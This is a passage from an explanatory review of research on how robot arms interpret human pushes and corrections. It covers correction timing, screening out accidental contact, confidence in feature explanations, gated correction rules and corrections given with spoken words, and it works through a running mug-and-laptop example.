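Song and colleagues acknowledge that the set of meanings is fixed in advance and that the system doesn't adapt to individual people. The fixed set matters more here, because the network must assign every contact to one of five classes. The woman reaching for her pen wanted none of the five, but the network has no "none" class. (A separate step tells deliberate contact from accidental contact.) The network's probabilities were well calibrated, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but the robot acts only on the most probable class. It could instead have kept both readings of a push, for example 55 per cent yield and 40 per cent guide.

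### The moment of the push

People also choose when to push, and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), from a group at Yale, studies whether a robot can learn from that choice. It uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people, each of whom supervised an arm dropping coloured shapes into matching holes. The experimenters had programmed some drops to go to a hole of the wrong colour or miss the holes altogether. Participants could take hold of the arm whenever they liked.

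The robot's problem was to work out where the person wanted the shape to go. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict, for any path and any goal, how likely a person is to step in at each moment. They then ran the prediction backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moment of push, path) ∝ P(moment of push | goal, path)

If the arm has been heading steadily for the red hole and someone grabs it, red is less likely to be the hole they want, because a person who wanted red would have had little reason to step in.

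At the start of a push, combining its timing with where the person took hold and which way she began to move located the goal more accurately than timing alone or place and direction alone. This held only for pushes in the first 90 per cent of the path. When Wang and colleagues included the very last corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than place and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go almost exactly over the right hole.

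That last result may not apply to limits. When someone lets go of a coloured block, its position more or less shows where they want it. When the woman lets go of the mug, say 15 cm from the laptop, its position shows only one place she accepts, and her limit could be anywhere closer in. The moment she stepped in might therefore be more informative than it was in the colour task. These experiments didn't test this, because nobody in them was guarding a forbidden zone.

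Wang and colleagues also studied what prompts people to correct a robot. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that people step in when the robot's motion becomes inefficient by some measure. A model with seven inputs, including how smoothly the arm moved and whether it was heading for the right place, predicted corrections better than one that used only efficiency, though no single input was decisive. Removing the distance to the goal from the inputs improved predictions for corrections in the first 70 to 90 per cent of the path, which suggests that people watch how the arm is moving more than how far it has to go.

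### Before the push and after it

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) draws separate rankings from the robot's motion before and after a push. It assumes that the motion was getting steadily worse before the push, so it ranks each moment below the previous one. After the push, it ranks each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the robot's planned path.

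Rankings from after the push were better for finding the goal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true distributions of goals was 0.073, against 0.159 for rankings from before the push. Rankings from before the push were better for forecasting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 for rankings from after it. Combining the two did about as well as the better one on each test.

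To test whether the order of events mattered, Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the history of learned values and reran the forecasts. The error rose significantly for every method except the one trained only on the point-by-point rankings from after the push. The combined method also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen, which suggests that people broadly agree on what a deteriorating motion looks like. The method has not yet controlled a robot. Wang and Fitzgerald also supplied the true goal for the forecasts, and a robot that already knew what a person wanted would need less correction.

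This suggests looking at the few seconds before a push to interpret it. If the mug had been moving toward the laptop for two seconds before the woman pushed, the laptop is a good explanation. If the arm had been moving exactly as it does every morning, the cause may be something the robot wasn't tracking.

*Q-OIL* adds a different trigger, the stall in progress mentioned earlier. Eight people supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. For each moment, the researchers compared the value of the robot's situation with its value a set number of steps before. They then built a simple model in which the probability of a takeover has one fixed value if the gain over those steps is below a threshold and another if it isn't.

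On held-out test data, the stall model detected 61 per cent of the moments when people were in control, while a model based on single bad actions detected 45 per cent. Both models had low precision. The stall model's predictions of an intervention were right 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for random guesses at the true rate. So a takeover is about twice as likely as usual when the robot stalls, but most stalls pass without one.

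The instructions probably contributed to this pattern, because the researchers asked participants to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress. Participants also used a desktop controller and never touched an arm. Still, the finding points to a misreading that robots should guard against. Suppose the arm pauses beside the laptop for five seconds while it replans, and the woman nudges it onward. The nudge looks like a constraint correction because it happened near the laptop and pointed away from it, but she may just have been tired of waiting.

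The takeovers in *Q-OIL* weren't good demonstrations either. Thirty per cent of them left the robot further from success than before, and 83 per cent made slower progress than a trained expert policy would have. A person who takes hold of the arm to get it out of trouble may put it somewhere convenient, so the robot shouldn't assume she wanted it there.

### How a good robot changes the pushes it gets

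When people push a robot also depends on what they think of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, ran the colour-matching task with 60 people, who each supervised 64 trials. They programmed the arm to succeed in 75 per cent of trials for half the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. They also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion took a short, efficient route. Legible motion exaggerated its curve so that an onlooker could guess the target early. Illegible motion headed towards the wrong holes first. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but neither was true.

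People corrected the competent arm earlier than the incompetent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and so correct it later. With legible motion, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds for the competent arm and 14.8 seconds for the incompetent one. With predictable motion, the averages were 13.5 and 14.3 seconds. When people stepped in, the competent arm had 14 to 16 per cent of its path left, and the incompetent arm had 4 to 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and act on the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion did not lead people to correct significantly earlier or judge more accurately.

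These timing results are somewhat weaker than they look, because the tests treat all 1,950 corrections as independent even though each person supplied many of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the statistics.

The rates of missed and unnecessary corrections need more care. Wang and colleagues report that people missed more necessary corrections with the incompetent arm and made more unnecessary ones with the competent arm:

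| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Planned failures | 1,440 | 480 |
| Corrections analysed | 1,411 | 539 |
| Failures that people did not correct, as reported | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected, as reported | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The percentages don't match the number of corrections. If people had missed 11.3 per cent of the incompetent arm's 1,440 failures and interrupted 2 per cent of its 480 successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the analysis includes 1,411.

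The figures fit if somebody swapped the labels. If people missed 4.1 per cent of the incompetent arm's failures, or 59, then they corrected 1,381 failures and the other 30 corrections interrupted successes. Those 30 are 2.1 per cent of all corrections, and the 59 missed failures are 11.6 per cent of the 509 uncorrected trials, which matches the reported figures almost exactly. The match is looser for the competent arm, probably because the published rates are averages over people and a few participants seem to have interrupted the arm far more than the rest.

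On this reading, people missed 7.1 per cent of the competent arm's failures and 4.1 per cent of the incompetent arm's, as the experimenters had originally expected. The gap was no longer significant after the experimenters left out each person's first four trials, so it may have reflected people getting used to the arm. People interrupted about 6 per cent of successes in both groups, so the competent arm received more unnecessary corrections only because it had more successes to interrupt. This reading is reconstructed from published numbers, and only the raw data could confirm it.

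Wang and colleagues also found that how hard someone pushes is a weak guide to how precise their correction is. Designers of learning methods often assume that more effort means a more precise correction. The link was positive, but the strongest rank correlation in any group was 0.18, where 1 would mean that effort and precision rose together perfectly. For the incompetent arm with legible motion, it was 0.01.

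### Late pushes and missing ones

Xie and colleagues' method, which learns a limit from the place and direction of a push, goes wrong when people push late. People usually pushed late in the colour-matching task, where corrections before 70 per cent of the path made up only 6.5 per cent of the data. Wang and Fitzgerald's study of temporal preferences excluded corrections in the last tenth of the path, which left 876, so on these counts roughly three-quarters of corrections came in that last tenth.

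Waiting was sensible in that task, since a block on its way to the wrong hole does no harm until the gripper lets go. Someone guarding a laptop would probably act sooner. But the difference of 0.8 to 1.2 seconds between the competent and the incompetent arm could easily affect how a robot learns a limit. If the mug approaches the laptop at 10 cm per second, a delay of that length brings it 8 to 12 cm closer. After a week of poor performance by the robot, the woman might expect less of it and push later, so it would record a smaller limit even though hers hadn't changed. Where she makes a late push depends on her limit, her reaction time and her opinion of the robot, and one push isn't enough to separate their effects.

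When no push comes, the robot learns even less, unless it knows that someone was watching. Suppose it estimates a 50 per cent chance that passing the laptop at 12 cm breaks the woman's limit. It passes at 12 cm and she does nothing. If she watches as closely as the study's participants did, she will miss about 7 per cent of real breaches and interrupt about 6 per cent of harmless passes. The probability of a breach then falls to about 7 per cent, so when a paid supervisor with one clear job does nothing, that is strong evidence that the robot has not broken a limit.

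Now suppose she is writing an email and looks at the arm only 30 per cent of the time. She would react to about 28 per cent of breaches, so the same silence lowers the probability only to 42 per cent. Ten silent passes would lower it to about 4 per cent if she looked up at random each time. If she always sits with her back to the arm, silent passes don't lower it at all.

Even a watchful person leaves small problems uncorrected, because pushing an arm takes effort. The failures in the study were obvious, a block in the wrong hole or on the bench, and participants thought their pay depended on catching them. A person has less reason to correct a mug that passes slightly closer than she would like. If she watches it pass at 12 cm and does nothing, the robot can reasonably lower its estimate of the probability that 12 cm breaks an absolute limit, but it has learned very little about whether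 she would have preferred 20 cm.

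## Screening out accidents and reactions to passing events

Some contacts are accidents or reactions to passing events. The woman at the table might knock the arm with her elbow as she turns round, or push it aside because a cat has jumped up in front of it. In both cases the arm should give way, then carry the mug along its usual path the next day.

The accidental knock with her elbow is not a correction, because she didn't mean to change what the arm was doing. The push she made because of the cat is a one-off correction, deliberate and sensible at the time. A robot that checks only whether she meant to touch it will screen out the knock but not the push. To screen out both, it also has to work out whether its features can explain the push and when the same correction would apply again.

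### Was the contact deliberate?

Engineers traditionally prevented accidental contact, for example with zones that kept people away from robots (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024, *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). Where people and robots do touch, *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a five-step sequence in which the robot detects the contact, finds which link it was on, estimates the force, classifies the contact and reacts. According to the same paper, in practice people set up collaborative robots to stop at the first contact without analysing it.

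Their own robot stops only if the estimated force exceeds a limit for the human body. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons in a brief impact and 140 newtons if the robot is clamping the hand against something. On a mock pick-and-place job, this raised productivity by more than 45 per cent. But the estimate depends on the speed and effective mass of the part of the robot that was touched, so it measures how much the contact could hurt. It gives the same number for an elbow bumping the arm as for a hand pushing the arm away from a laptop.

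*Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly* lists two older cues for telling a knock from a hand taking hold of the arm. One is how fast the joint torques change, and the other is which frequencies the signal contains. A knock tends to make the torque jump, whereas a hand usually builds up force more slowly.

Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, trained neural networks to find such differences, using the same model of arm as Losey and colleagues. The robot first computes the joint torque that its own motion doesn't account for. If the task involves contact, such as wiping a table, the robot also subtracts the force it expects from the table, learned from five runs with nobody touching the robot. The remainder should come from a person.

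One network then detects whether anyone is touching the arm at each moment. If someone is, a second network classifies the contact as intentional or accidental. Both are long short-term memory networks, which carry information forward from earlier readings. They receive only the size of the torque or force, not its direction, so the second network must distinguish the two kinds of contact by how that size rises and falls. One person provided all the training data, 870 seconds for the first network and 313 for the second, at 50 readings a second.

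| Readings classified correctly | Person who supplied the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or no contact | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Intentional or accidental | 89.3% | 81.6% |

With the new people, the network recognised most intentional contact but only 66 or 73 per cent of accidental contact, a weakness that the second figure doesn't show. (Lippi and colleagues don't label which axis of their table holds the true classes, so either percentage could be right.) In both cases, a reading of "intentional" roughly triples the odds that the contact was deliberate. If accidental and deliberate contact are equally common, about a quarter of the readings marked intentional are accidents. A reading of "accidental" is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the contact was an accident by five or six.

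Those figures are for single readings, and the network does better as a contact goes on. In one trial it recognised an intentional contact within a second. That is long compared with the contacts Song and colleagues recorded, which lasted between half a second and two seconds. A knock may be over before the network has enough readings to recognise it. The accidents in the training data were also presumably staged, and a person who has agreed to bump into a robot may do it differently from one who hasn't noticed it.

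Lippi and colleagues use the classification of the contact to choose the arm's reaction. After an accidental contact, the arm retreats until it is about 40 cm from the person. If someone deliberately grabs the gripper, the arm yields like a damped weight. If they deliberately push elsewhere on the arm, it changes posture while the gripper keeps to its path. In every case, the arm then returns to its task without learning from the contact.

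A robot that learns from physical contact should scale each update by the probability that the contact was deliberate. If it updates its weights fully on every contact classified as intentional, it will learn from some accidental bumps. If it ignores every contact classified as accidental, it will miss some real pushes. Scaling the updates would limit both errors, although it would also slow learning from deliberate pushes.

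### Can the robot's features explain the push?

The push she made because of the cat was deliberate, so testing for accidents won't screen it out. The error comes afterward, because the robot can explain the push only with the features it has. If those are clearance from the laptop and uprightness of the mug, the update described earlier will attribute the push to one or both of them, even though she was reacting to the cat.

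Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that keeping a probability for every set of weights doesn't solve this, because the robot finds the most likely of its hypotheses without accounting for the possibility that all of them are wrong. They therefore estimate situational confidence, β, alongside the weights.

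β comes from a common model of human behaviour in which people choose good actions more often than bad ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × cost). When β is zero, people act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push, on the reasoning that a push will look nearly random to a robot that lacks the feature it was about.

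Suppose the push bent the path so that the mug gained 5 cm of clearance from the laptop. Many other pushes would have gained the same 5 cm, some with less effort. The robot compares the woman's push only with these alternatives. They all produce the same features, so the unknown weights add the same amount to the cost of each one and cancel out. Only the effort remains:

P(u | features reached, β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × e^(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

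Here u is the push, u\* is the smallest push that would have reached the same features, λ is the price of effort as before, and k is the number of directions in which she could have pushed, one for each joint. The difference ‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖² is the effort she wasted, if changing those features was all she wanted. Wasted effort makes the exponential term favour a small β, while β^(k/2) favours a large one. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives the β that makes the push most probable:

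β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

In an invented example, the push is a force in a plane, so k is 2, and λ is 0.01. If clearance grows in proportion to the part of the force that points directly away from the laptop, then that part alone is the smallest force that gives the same clearance.

| Her push | Angle from "directly away from the laptop" | Least force for the same clearance | β |
|---|---|---|---|
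| 10 newtons | 20° | 9.4 newtons | 8.5 |
| 10 newtons | 70° | 3.4 newtons | 1.1 |
| 20 newtons | 20° | 18.8 newtons | 2.1 |

In the second row she is mostly holding the arm back so the cat can get past, and the extra clearance is a side effect. She could have gotten that clearance with a third of the force, so β is low. The third row shows a drawback of the formula. Her aim is as good as in the first row, but because she pushes twice as hard, she wastes four times as much effort and β falls to a quarter. So someone who always pushes hard will look harder to explain.

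### From confidence to learning

The size of β is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on λ. To calibrate it, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm once each, changing the height of a cup above the table, its angle or its distance from the person. They then computed β for each push twice, with and without the corrected feature in the robot's model. β was significantly higher when the model included that feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still noticeably changed the features the model did include, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach.

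From those two sets of values, the robot can turn a new β into a probability p that its features explain the push. The calculation of p also takes into account how much the features changed. The weight update is then the one that Losey and colleagues derived, multiplied by p:

new θ = old θ + αp(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

In the earlier example, one push raised the weight on clearance from 0 to 0.2, and the arm switched to the wide path once the weight passed 0.167. If p is 0.9, the weight rises to 0.18 and the arm takes the wide path. If p is 0.1, it rises to 0.02 and the arm keeps to the direct path the next day, which is right if she was making room for a cat. But small updates add up, and nine such pushes would also bring the weight to 0.18. If she makes room for the cat every morning, the arm could eventually learn to avoid the laptop.

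Bobu and colleagues compared this with the ordinary update in a study of 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The arm either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another.

When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the intended path (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted around less (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, though 12 people are too few to rule out a small loss from screening the pushes. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not feel that the robot completed the task better or understood them better, which is unsurprising because a robot with no feature for what they wanted can't learn it, even if it avoids learning something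 wrong.

The study is good evidence that β can detect a missing feature. It is only indirect evidence about accidental pushes and reactions to passing events, because every participant was correcting something that mattered for the whole task. The method also needs to be calibrated by hand. If the expected spread of feature changes in unexplained pushes is set much too small or much too large, the robot learns from every push.

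### A cat is a missing feature

The robot often has no feature for a hand or a cat in its way. The designer gave it features for the laptop, the table and the angle of the mug, but didn't anticipate a cat. So a push to avoid the cat should get a low β, and the robot should learn little from it.

That depends on where the cat is. If it sits between the mug and the laptop, pushing the mug away from the cat also pushes it directly away from the laptop, as in the first row of the table, and β comes out high. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem when they asked people to guide the arm through a whole motion while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of the motions also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the motion was meant to avoid the laptop. When people ignored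 the laptop and took the shortest path round their bodies, the robot had low confidence in every explanation.

Bobu and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their work is that a robot can lack the right feature and still explain a push fairly well with the features it has. One push can't reveal the mistake, but several different pushes can, because a wrong explanation that fits one is less likely to fit them all. The problem is worse for a robot that can represent more things. The neural network that Mehta and Losey trained has no fixed list of features and could probably find some explanation for almost any single push, so a high β would be weak evidence that the explanation is right.

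*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also uses variety, in this case across full demonstrations. A feature people consistently care about varies little from one demonstration to the next, while a feature varies a lot when they have not shown it clearly. The same reasoning could help with pushes. If the woman leaves the mug about 20 cm from the laptop every time, while its height and its distance from everything else vary, she probably cares about the laptop. If she was avoiding a cat, the mug's distance from the laptop would change with where the cat was sitting.

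A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that its model of how people push is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues state that their method can't tell which. In one test, people had to guide the arm so that a cup stayed close to the table. The robot had that feature, and the ideal motion for it drops the cup to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked noisy under the robot's model. A single demonstration didn't give a clear answer, but all 12 together did. One push that is awkward because the person is sitting down may look just like a push made for a reason the robot can't represent.

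How the robot should respond to an unexplained push therefore depends on which features it might lack. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that assists nearby could discard the push and carry on. Discarding is right for a push prompted by the cat, but wrong if she pushed because she never wants hot coffee to pass over her lap and the robot has no feature for laps. Both pushes get a low β, so the robot would discard both. She could teach the missing feature with the feature traces that Ngui and colleagues built on, but only once somebody has realised that it is missing.

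Adding a feature every time is also risky, because old features can conflict with new ones. In an example in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user wrongly believes that a bowl matters and tells a coffee-carrying robot to go near it, so the robot adds a feature for closeness to bowls. Later the user wants the coffee kept away from a laptop. When the bowl and the laptop overlap, the old feature pulls the arm towards the laptop while the new one pushes it away. A robot that added a permanent feature for every passing event, such as a cat appearing, would collect many unneeded features like this one.

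### When does the correction apply again?

The alternative is to store a correction together with the situation it belongs to. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, do this with a gate, a condition that says when a learned correction applies. Their robot runs on a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and they leave that model unchanged. When a person takes control to fix a mistake, the system builds a small rule:

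cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. The correction term measures the error, such as how far a mug tilts from upright, and the task term keeps the robot moving towards its goal. This λ is separate from the weight on effort above. When the gate is 0, the whole cost is 0, so a rule about placing mugs doesn't affect anything else the robot does.

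A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, proposes the rule from the task, the person's description of the correction, and the movements of the relevant objects before and after the takeover. Its proposal is a guess, since several reasons usually fit one takeover, so the system tests each proposal against every recorded takeover of the same type.

The system checks each rule using a score, the gate multiplied by the correction term. The average score must be higher in the moments before the takeover than while the person was in control. If the robot carried on afterwards, the average before the takeover must also be higher than the average for that later period. If a rule fails for any one takeover, the system sends it back to the vision-language model for revision. After a fixed number of attempts, the system keeps the last version even if it still fails.

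The robot also needs a threshold score at which to act on the rule. The system sets this to the lowest score reached in the moments before any of the takeovers while the gate was open. Suppose the rule for the mug is "when carrying a full cup near an open laptop, keep 30 cm away", and the score is the number of centimetres by which the arm falls short. Before one takeover the mug went from 25 cm to 12 cm away, so the score rose from 5 to 18. Before another it went from 22 cm to 15 cm, so the score rose from 8 to 15. The threshold is therefore 5, and from then on the robot starts to correct itself whenever the mug comes within 25 cm of the laptop.

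With the lowest score as the threshold, the rule would have triggered before every recorded takeover, as intended. But the earliest and most cautious takeover then sets the threshold for all the others. If she grabbed the arm unusually early one morning because she was nervous, the robot will act early from then on.

A further check requires the score to have exceeded the threshold at some point before each takeover. Since the threshold is the lowest score from those same moments, almost any rule whose gate opened before every takeover will pass. The check is still useful for screening out passing events. If the proposed rule is about a cat that was present on only one of three occasions, the gate stays shut before the other two takeovers and the rule fails.

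The checks can't tell from a single takeover whether she was reacting to the cat or the laptop. Both were there and the arm was getting closer to both, so a rule about either would pass. If the system picks the cat, the gate limits the damage, because a rule about cats does nothing on a morning without one. A one-off correction can therefore be worth keeping, as long as the robot stores it with a condition that rarely holds. The bigger risk is that the system picks the laptop when she was reacting to the cat, and the robot then goes wide around the laptop every day.

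None of the checks include runs in which nobody stepped in, so a gate that is open far too often can pass as long as it was open before each takeover and the score fell afterwards. Bahety and colleagues tested a single rule against hitting a coffee machine's steam handle in ten new scenes. They steered the arm towards the handle in each scene, and the rule prevented all ten collisions. They report no trials in which the rule should not have triggered, so the test doesn't show how often it would interfere unnecessarily.

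### What the person still has to supply

The system improved the robot with few corrections. Bahety and colleagues report 5 to 8 per task in their summary of the results and 3 to 6 in their account of the real-robot trials. On a real arm, in jobs such as loading a coffee pod and putting an item on a shelf, the robot completed an average of 61.0 per cent of a task's stages, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. In a simulated coffee-mug task, the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time after eight corrections, while retraining the model on people's corrections gave a 28 per cent success rate.

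The rules also worked with new object positions and new rooms, where the retrained model did much worse in simulation. On the real arm, the advantage was statistically clear in the original set-up and in new scenes, but the new method tied with the original, uncorrected model when only the object positions changed.

But the robot did not identify the type of each correction itself. For each takeover, the person supplied a correction type, which told the system which takeovers belonged together, and a description in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". Bahety and colleagues say that the motion alone leaves it unclear which property mattered. If the woman labelled a push for the cat and a push for the laptop as the same type, the system would look for one rule to cover both and either fail or settle on an odd one. If she pushed and said nothing, the system would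 have no description to work from.

The rules are also still penalties. The robot samples several possible movements, predicts each one's total penalty across the rules that apply, and picks the movement with the lowest total. If every sampled movement passes over the laptop, the robot will still move its arm over it. A gate therefore determines when a correction applies, but not whether the person would ever let the robot trade it off against other rules.

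### Three readings on one scale

A robot could combine this evidence by keeping a probability for each of the three interpretations and updating them at every push. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that before any push, the robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a limit, 0.5 to a preference and 0.3 to a one-off correction. The woman then pushes the mug away from the laptop with no other person or cat near the arm. For each reading, the robot needs a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this if that reading were right. The likelihood is high for a limit or a preference, since either could explain a push when nothing is in the way. It is low for a one-off correction, which would probably be a response to something in the way. The robot multiplies each probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the three so that the results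 add up to 1.

| What the robot sees | Likelihoods (limit, preference, one-off) | Limit | Preference | One-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A push, with nobody near the arm | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| The same push the next day | 0.9, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.004 |
| The same push when she is short of time | 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.0004 |

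For the first push, the products are 0.16, 0.35 and 0.03, and dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives the second row. By the next day, the one-off explanation has almost no probability left. The last push tests a trade-off, and it is the first that makes a limit more likely than a preference.

The first likelihoods depend on what the robot detected. Suppose somebody's hand had been in the path, and the likelihoods were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of the one-off reading would have risen to 63 per cent. If she had made the same push the next day with no hand there, it would have dropped to 11 per cent. A camera that records what was near the arm is therefore valuable, and a first mistake about a passing event is fairly easy to undo unless the robot has already changed its behaviour so much that she has no reason to push again.

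The three probabilities always add up to 1, so this update has the weakness that Bobu and colleagues criticised. If she pushed because the arm was squeaking, the robot would still divide its belief among the three readings. Situational confidence can help by reducing the effect of a push that none of the robot's features explain.

The table also overstates how much repetition helps to tell a limit from a preference. The second push raised the odds of a limit over a preference by half only because the numbers lump mild and strong preferences together, and repetition can rule out only the mild ones. Suppose that half of the women with a preference push 30 per cent of the time and the other half push 90 per cent of the time, as often as a woman with a limit. The probability of a limit then never rises above 48 per cent, however many ordinary mornings a woman repeats the push. One push when she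 is short of time, with the table's likelihoods, would raise it to 73 per cent.

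## Adding words and asking questions

If the woman at the table says "mind my laptop" while she pushes, the robot can rule out several explanations that fit the force equally well, such as that she wanted the mug nearer the table edge. She still hasn't said whether the rule has exceptions, so the robot may have to ask her and then understand her reply.

### A sentence spoken with the push

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends the update rule of Losey and colleagues to include what a person says during a correction. It uses two language models. The first identifies which features the person's words concern. The second outputs a proposed change to each weight, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Both models also receive a description of the scene, the current weights and how much the push changed each feature.

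For a marked feature, their update simplifies to

change in weight = (s × p + α × μ) / (s + α)

Here p is the change the push alone would have made, μ is the change the second model proposes, and α is the step size. The number s is close to zero when the second model is confident and large when it isn't. The result is an average of p and μ that leans towards the words when they are clear and towards the push when they are vague. For an unmarked feature, α shrinks almost to zero, so the feature's weight hardly changes.

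Here is the push from the earlier worked example, which started from weights of 0 on clearance and 0.5 on uprightness, with invented outputs from the language models:

| What she says | Features marked | Proposed changes (clearance, uprightness) | s | New weight on clearance | New weight on uprightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| "Watch out!" | Both | +0.3, +0.1 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
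| "Keep it away from the laptop" | Clearance | +0.6, 0 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

"Watch out!" adds almost nothing to the push. The specific sentence protects the weight on uprightness and raises the weight on clearance from 0.2 to 0.47. The old clearance weight was only just enough to keep the arm off the laptop. With the new one, the penalty on path length has to rise to about 2.8 times its old value before the arm crosses the laptop again.

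But "never carry it over my laptop" could only make the second model propose a larger number, which is still a penalty.

### How much the words helped

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm that had to carry an object around an obstacle. Moving away from the obstacle also took the arm away from its goal, so a push was ambiguous. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and true weights, both normalized. The error was 0.102 with pushes alone, 0.100 when words were used only to mark the relevant features, and 0.044 with the full method. In this task, then, the gain came from the proposed direction and size of the change.

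A version that left the push out of the update did as well, with an error of 0.043. This doesn't show that the push is unnecessary, because the models in this "language only" version still received the feature changes that the push had caused. Performance dropped when Abi Nader and colleagues withheld those changes. The simulated sentences, such as "Avoid the obstacle", were also fairly easy to match with a feature.

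According to the abstract, the method cuts the error by over 70 per cent. It cut the error by about 56 per cent on the arm, and by 87 per cent, from 0.594 to 0.076, in a simulated driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle.

Real people gave less helpful instructions. Twelve expert users corrected a Franka arm with a desktop controller while speaking into a microphone, and both versions that used language did better than pushes alone. Then 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. This time the full method had a lower error than both the language-only version (p = 0.015) and the version without words (p = 0.040). When participants gave instructions that matched none of the robot's features, such as "move to the right lane", the method relied more on the steering. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. Another said "coin" for "cone",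 and the language model inferred the right word because the scene contained a cone and no coin.

Participants ranked the full method first and found it more understandable and more collaborative than learning from the wheel alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. None of them pushed a robot arm, and the experimenters showed them the desired behaviour beforehand, so they did not have to put their own wishes into words.

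The words also arrive 2.8 to 6 seconds late, because recording took about a second, transcription one or two, and the two language models 0.4 to 1.5 seconds each. A mug moving at 10 cm per second travels 28 to 60 cm in that time. A robot therefore has to respond to the push at once and later add the words to what it has learned. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models running in parallel would bring the delay below a second.

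### Telling the robot what to ignore

A sentence about the laptop also implies that other things don't matter, at least for this correction. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses that implication to train a neural network that scores a robot's states. In the task, an arm hands over a coffee mug near a laptop and a person. The network's input is 19 numbers, which include the positions of the gripper, the table and the laptop. Given "stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.

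During training, Hwang and colleagues add random noise to each number marked irrelevant and penalize the network if its score changes. The network learns to ignore those numbers but can still use one if the demonstrations give strong evidence that it matters. Setting the marked numbers to zero would be simpler, but then one wrong mark would remove information the robot needs. Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15 per cent better than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, using up to 4.7 times less data.

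They also handle instructions that leave something out. If a person says only "stay away", a second language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding. The method learns from whole demonstrations, but the same comparison should work for a push if the planned path replaces the shortest path and the bent path replaces the demonstration.

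When several completions fit, the language model returns all of them, and each becomes extra training data. Interpreting a push this way would be risky. If a cat and a laptop were both near the arm, "stay away" would produce one rule about cats and one about laptops, though the woman probably meant only one.

Each simulated preference gave every feature a weight of 1, −1 or 0, so here too the robot learned whether a person wanted distance from the laptop but not how much. No simulated person had a limit.

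### "Careful" and "never"

"Careful with the laptop" identifies the object but not the reason for the correction. The speaker might have an absolute limit, might accept the shortcut on a busy morning, or might have just seen the mug wobble.

People use the word "never" loosely, even though it sounds definite. Someone who says "never call me before nine" usually still wants a call if their house is on fire. In Wilde and colleagues' traffic-rule study, nearly everyone later accepted an alternative to the path that best followed their own rules.

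Hearing "never" is still evidence of a limit. After one push with nobody near the arm, the earlier example gave a 30 per cent probability to a limit, 65 to a preference and 6 to a one-off correction. Suppose a woman with a limit would say "never" nine times in ten, one with a preference three times in ten, and one reacting to a passing event one time in twenty. Hearing it then raises the probability of a limit to 57 per cent. With the same numbers, a push made when she is short of time would be equally strong evidence. But these numbers probably overstate the evidence from the word, because saying "never" takes almost no effort, while pushing the arm away uses time she is short of.

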